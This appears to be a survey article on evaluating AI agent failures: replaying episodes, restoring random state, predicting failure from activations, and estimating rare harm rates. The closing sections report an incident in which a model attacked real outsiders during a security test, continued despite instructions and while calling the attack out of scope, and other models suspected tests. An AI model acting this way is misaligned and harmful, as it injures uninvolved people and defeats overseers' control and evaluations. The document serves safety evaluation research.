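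The rule can assign blame to a good decision when the environment is random. In the recorded episode, the delivery robot crossed the bridge, skidded, braked and hit a cyclist. If it chooses again during the skid, following its usual policy, the chance of harm falls from 1 to 0.66. The rule selects this step because it is the latest one with a clear effect, even though braking was the best option. Most of the improvement comes from redrawing the random outcome on the road. If the robot is forced to brake again, the chance of harm is 0.60, so braking was better than its average choice.

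Shah also uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for a failure between steps that cause it only in combination. In one test, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and each did so with probability 0.3. When both had gone wrong, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, compared with a correct total of 0.91, and assigned a third, irrelevant step about zero. Shah checked accuracy only on artificial models like this one, and the demonstrations with agents used simulated tools with reproducible replies.

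### Restoring the luck as well as the state

Two snapshots can look identical but lead to different futures. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in an environment where tools failed at random. They used a scripted agent instead of a language model, so the agent's choices added no randomness. They took snapshots at 24 states, restored them and compared what followed with the original run.

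The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The files and recorded data matched exactly, and the random number generator had the same starting value, or seed. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but the original run had already used part of that sequence, so the restored runs started at a different position and had different tool failures. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position, all 24 states matched the original run at both failure rates.

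Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, because all five copies of each state shared the same wrong position. Comparing final results would not have revealed it either, because the scripted agent retried failed calls and always ended with the same result.

How accurate a replay has to be depends on the question. To find out what would have happened with the same luck, the investigator has to restore the position of the random stream. Even this may not be enough if the agent then acts differently, because with a single stream, one extra tool call uses up a random number and changes the luck of every later call. To estimate a prefix value, the investigator needs continuations with independent luck and the right probabilities. If 24 continuations all used the same random numbers, the same calls might fail in every run, and the investigator could mistake one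 piece of bad luck for a point of no return.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how often restored runs agree with the original, and criticise Causal Agent Replay and several similar methods for not doing so. Exact agreement may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers because, as Shah notes, such models can give different answers to the same prompt even at settings meant to remove randomness.

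Strict checks also have a drawback. Shen and colleagues tried to reproduce 94 runs and succeeded with only 70. Most of the others printed values that changed from one run to the next, such as random identifiers. Rejecting these runs makes the measurements cleaner, but in a noisier environment the same rule would remove the episodes in which chance played the largest part.

### Predicting failure from a model's activations

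Restarts take a lot of time and compute, so some researchers look for signs of failure in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from these activations whether an agent would fail. They tested three small models in a crafting game and a simulated online shop, with 800 episodes for each model in each environment. In most cases, the activations gave a useful prediction after the agent's first action. At that stage, classifiers that used only visible behaviour, such as error messages and the length of the agent's output, were barely better than chance.

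Ruan and colleagues used the predictions to stop episodes that seemed likely to fail, at any of the first six rounds. Thresholds chosen to keep 90% of the episodes that would have succeeded reduced the generated text by 24.7% to 60.2%, depending on the model and the task. Thresholds chosen to keep 95% reduced it by 13.6% to 45.0%. A formal guarantee of keeping 99% would require at least 299 successful test episodes, even for a rule that never stopped an episode.

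An early prediction of failure does not show that anything has gone wrong yet. The agent may have a task it usually fails, like the many that Shen and colleagues left out. Its probability of failure under its own policy is then high from the start, and the activations may reflect the difficulty of the task. A classifier trained on final results also cannot show whether a different action would have helped, but restarts can test this by changing the action.

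Naagarajan and Streif used activations to detect failures in finished runs. They measured how far each step's activations were from those in successful runs and scored the run by its most unusual step. This ranked a failed run above a successful one 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Transcript length scored 64.0%, step count 71.6%, and a language model acting as judge 43.3%. After they corrected for length, the activations scored 67.9%, so part of the signal came from failed runs tending to be longer. They recommend using such scores to decide which runs people should review first. An investigator could also use them to choose which episodes are worth several hundred restarts.

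## Judging an agent from repeated runs

Restarts can show how the danger changed during one recorded episode. To judge the agent, an investigator can run many whole episodes from the start and count how many end in harm. Over many runs the effects of chance average out, so the share of harmful runs settles near the agent's own-policy harm probability at the start.

An agent's harm rate includes risk that no agent could have avoided, so the investigator also has to run a baseline policy under the same conditions. If a robot's harm rate is 6.9% on the bridge and 2.2% on the detour, the excess risk of the bridge is 4.7 percentage points.

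### How many runs it takes

Suppose the runs are independent and each has the same probability p of harm. After k harmful runs out of n, the 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which k or fewer harmful runs would have a probability of only 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n,i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. An investigator who always uses this rule will set the bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

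With no harmful runs, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the **rule of three**. After a hundred harmless runs, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 3%. One harmful run in the hundred would raise the bound to 4.7%, and two would raise it to 6.2%. It takes 42 harmless runs to rule out the bridge's rate of 6.9%.

Telling two policies apart takes more runs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level that detects a real difference 80% of the time, each policy needs about

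n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. With p₁ = 0.069 for the bridge and p₂ = 0.0218 for the detour, this gives about 300 episodes per policy, in which the investigator should expect about 21 accidents on the bridge and 7 on the detour. Smaller differences are much more expensive. Telling the robot that always accelerates on the bridge (9.9%) from the one that always brakes there (6.9%) takes over 1,300 episodes each.

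The investigator should choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who tests at the 5% level every few runs and stops at the first significant difference will find false differences between identical agents far more than 5% of the time.

### Fixing one source of randomness at a time

A harm rate does not show whether the results vary because of the environment or because of the agent's own random choices. In a simulator, an engineer can find out by giving each its own random seed. Running the agent many times with the environment's seed e fixed shows how much its choices matter under the same luck. Repeating this with other seeds shows how much the luck matters. The law of total variance adds the two parts:

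Var(H) = E_e[Var(H | e)] + Var_e(E[H | e]).

The table shows 16 runs on a deliberately dangerous test course. The agent's seed determines which route the robot takes.

| Environment seed | Agent seed 1 (bridge) | Agent seed 2 (bridge) | Agent seed 3 (detour) | Agent seed 4 (detour) | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | 0 |
| 2 | Harm | Harm | Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
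| 3 | Harm | Harm | Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| 4 | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm | 1 |

Half the runs end in harm, so the total variance is 0.25. The variances within the four rows are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.125. The other 0.125 is the variance between the rows. By this calculation, the agent's choices and the environment each account for half the variation.

If the engineer fixes the agent's seed instead, the variance within each column is 0.1875, so the environment appears to account for 75%. The two designs give different results because some of the harm occurs only when the bridge is dangerous and the robot takes it, and each design attributes the variance from this combination to whichever factor it varies. The environment alone explains 50% of the variance, the agent alone 25%, and their interaction the remaining 25%. An engineer who can run only one of the designs should report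 which one.

Evaluators often cannot fix the seed of an agent that uses a language model on a provider's servers, so only the first design is available. In the environment, each random event should have its own stream of random numbers, so that an extra tool call does not change the random draws for later calls. With only a few runs per seed, some of the apparent variation between seeds is noise.

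### Comparing two agents under the same luck

An engineer who wants to compare two agents can run both on the same list of environment seeds, a method called **common random numbers**. The variance of the difference in one pair of runs is

Var(H_A − H_B) = Var(H_A) + Var(H_B) − 2 Cov(H_A, H_B).

If the same seeds tend to be bad for both agents, the covariance is positive and the difference is easier to measure. Suppose the simulator uses one random number for skids and another for collisions, and applies both to whichever route the robot takes. Every seed that causes harm on the detour then also causes harm on the bridge. The variance of the difference falls from 0.086 to 0.045, so the engineer needs about 160 seeds instead of 300.

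This works even if skids on the two real roads have separate causes, because how the simulator links the routes affects only the precision of the comparison, not the average difference. If the link made one route safe exactly when the other was dangerous, the covariance could be negative and the comparison would need more runs.

### Right once and right every time

Two agents with the same failure rate can fail in different ways. Suppose one agent has a 3% chance of failing at every task, and another always fails at 3% of tasks and never at the rest. Both succeed 97% of the time, so running each task only once can't distinguish them. If each agent attempts every task four times, the first gets all four right on 0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5% of tasks, and the second on 97%.

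*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency in 18 language models. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in families of four closely related versions. The models answered without tools, so repeated answers to the same question could differ only because of the model. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related versions, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

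A drop this large can occur without unusual instability, as the 88.5% in the example shows. It still matters to anyone planning to leave a model unsupervised, because a workflow with many steps needs all of them to succeed. The scores don't measure how often these models fail at simple questions in general, because each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing. That makes the exam harder than a random selection of easy questions. The failures were also wrong answers rather than harms.

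An agent can be consistent and still perform poorly. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered the same graduate economics problems in five waves. They scored 0.86 for consistency, where 1 means the answer never changed, but only 55% of their answers were correct. When a red herring was added to the problems, accuracy fell to 44% while consistency stayed about the same, at 0.87. A fixed-seed test would find little variation from such an agent, despite its frequent errors.

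### Harms too rare to count

Plain repetition becomes impractical when harm is very rare. Showing that a harm occurs in fewer than one in a million runs takes three million harmless runs, and measuring a rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs.

**Importance sampling** makes harm more common in a simulator and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a robot skids once in 1,000 trips, a skid causes an accident with probability 0.6, and nothing else causes accidents. The accident rate is 0.0006 per trip. The engineer makes the robot skid on half of the simulated trips and counts each accident as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of an accident. The average is still 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.002 = 0.0006, but the unaltered simulation would need about 700 times as many runs for the same precision. But the engineer has to know which events lead to harm. If the altered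 simulation almost never produces the real cause, the estimate will usually be far too low.

**Splitting** divides the path to harm into stages. The engineer runs the agent until some runs reach the first stage, restarts many copies from there, and repeats this for each later stage. The harm rate is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage. With three stages, each with a probability of 1 in 100, 10,000 runs per stage can measure a one-in-a-million risk with a standard error of about 17%. Plain repetition would need more than 30 million runs for the same precision.

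Both methods require control over the environment and deliberately produce many failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this can be dangerous if the failures are severe, and studies extrapolation instead.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from queries that have not yet caused a failure. A query that gets a harmless answer may still have a small probability p of getting a harmful one. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at the share S of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, theory suggests a straight line,

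log S = aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should be at about the point where S = 1/n, so extending the line gives a forecast for far more queries than anyone has tested. For example, suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold drop in the fraction of queries, to 4.5 and then to about 3.4. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have a probability of about 0.0004.

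A small chance of harm per query can also become a large one over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

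These forecasts depend on ten data points and assume that future queries resemble the tested ones, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. In most of their experiments, they read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, but with an agent in a noisy environment, an engineer would have to estimate each probability from repeated runs.

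*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from a similar method. The test used a random 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the risk in the other 70%. This was an easier task for two reasons. The second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so most originals probably appeared in both sets.

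### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 10 of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such action by Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 runs (21%, 95% confidence interval about 10% to 36%). The most serious attack happened in only one run, so it could have been due to chance.

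Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run from a point just before the attack. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so nobody was at risk. In each replay they added between 0 and 16 facts to the agent's summary of its earlier work, all indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. They tested nine different numbers of added facts, with 25 replays of each, for a total of 225 replays per model.

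Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 added facts. Applying the rule of three to the absence of any replay where it stopped puts its rate of continuing under those conditions at no less than about 88%. The attack was therefore not a fluke, at least from the point where the replays began. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays. Across ten models, the attack continued in 42% of replays, but Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it.

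Asking the model would have given a misleading answer. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 began saying more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack as often as before.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. These figures are not comparable with the 21%, which covers any unsanctioned action in a run from the start. A replay from a late point measures the danger once the agent has reached that point.

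Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model carried an unsanctioned attack through to its final stage.

| Model | Runs | Reached the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
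| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put GPT-5.5's rate below 0.6%, but its 500 runs were 100 scenarios repeated five times each. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, n runs with m repetitions per scenario are equivalent to only n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ρ = 0.5, the 500 runs are equivalent to 167 and the bound is 1.8%. If the repetitions always agreed, the bound would be 3%. Adding scenarios therefore usually gives more information than repeating old ones. Even with an effective sample of 100, the margin of error for Mythos 5 is only about 10 points, so its lead over the other models is clear.

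Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 may also have scored zero for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mainly described the attack as harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning mainly mentioned practical obstacles, so its rate might rise where an attack is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs filled the model's context (the text it can work with at once) before the scenario was due to end.

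### A replay is not the same draw

All these rates depend on the assumption that a replay is another draw from the same distribution as the original episode. That may be false, because the model may recognise a test or the environment may have changed. In the replays of the incident, a simulator replaced the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues also edited the starting summary, because the original described real people as simulated.

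Recognition can bias a rate in either direction. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it would not do to real people, while one that suspects a test of its conduct may behave unusually well. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as intended) much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether these models attacked less because of improved training or because they recognised the test. More runs would reduce random error but not this bias.

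One reply is that Mythos 5 had already attacked real people before the replays, which only had to show whether this was likely to happen again. In the new scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The attacks also continued across nine levels of added information and many scenarios, so they are less likely to have depended on one unrealistic detail.

Järviniemi and colleagues also argue that harmful behaviour counts as evidence even when the model describes its environment as simulated, because Mythos 5 wrongly described its targets that way in the real incident. They cite OpenAI's report that one of its models indicated that it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

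A changed environment is less of a problem for comparisons between agents. If the simulator makes attacks look easier than they are, it does so for every model, so running the original agent alongside the new ones is fairer than comparing new results with old records. This does not correct for recognition, which differs between models.

These replies support the high rates better than the low ones. An agent that often attacks in a replay has shown that it will attack in at least some conditions. For Opus 5.5, 300 runs without a completed attack put an upper bound on the rate only in situations the model would treat the same way as this test.
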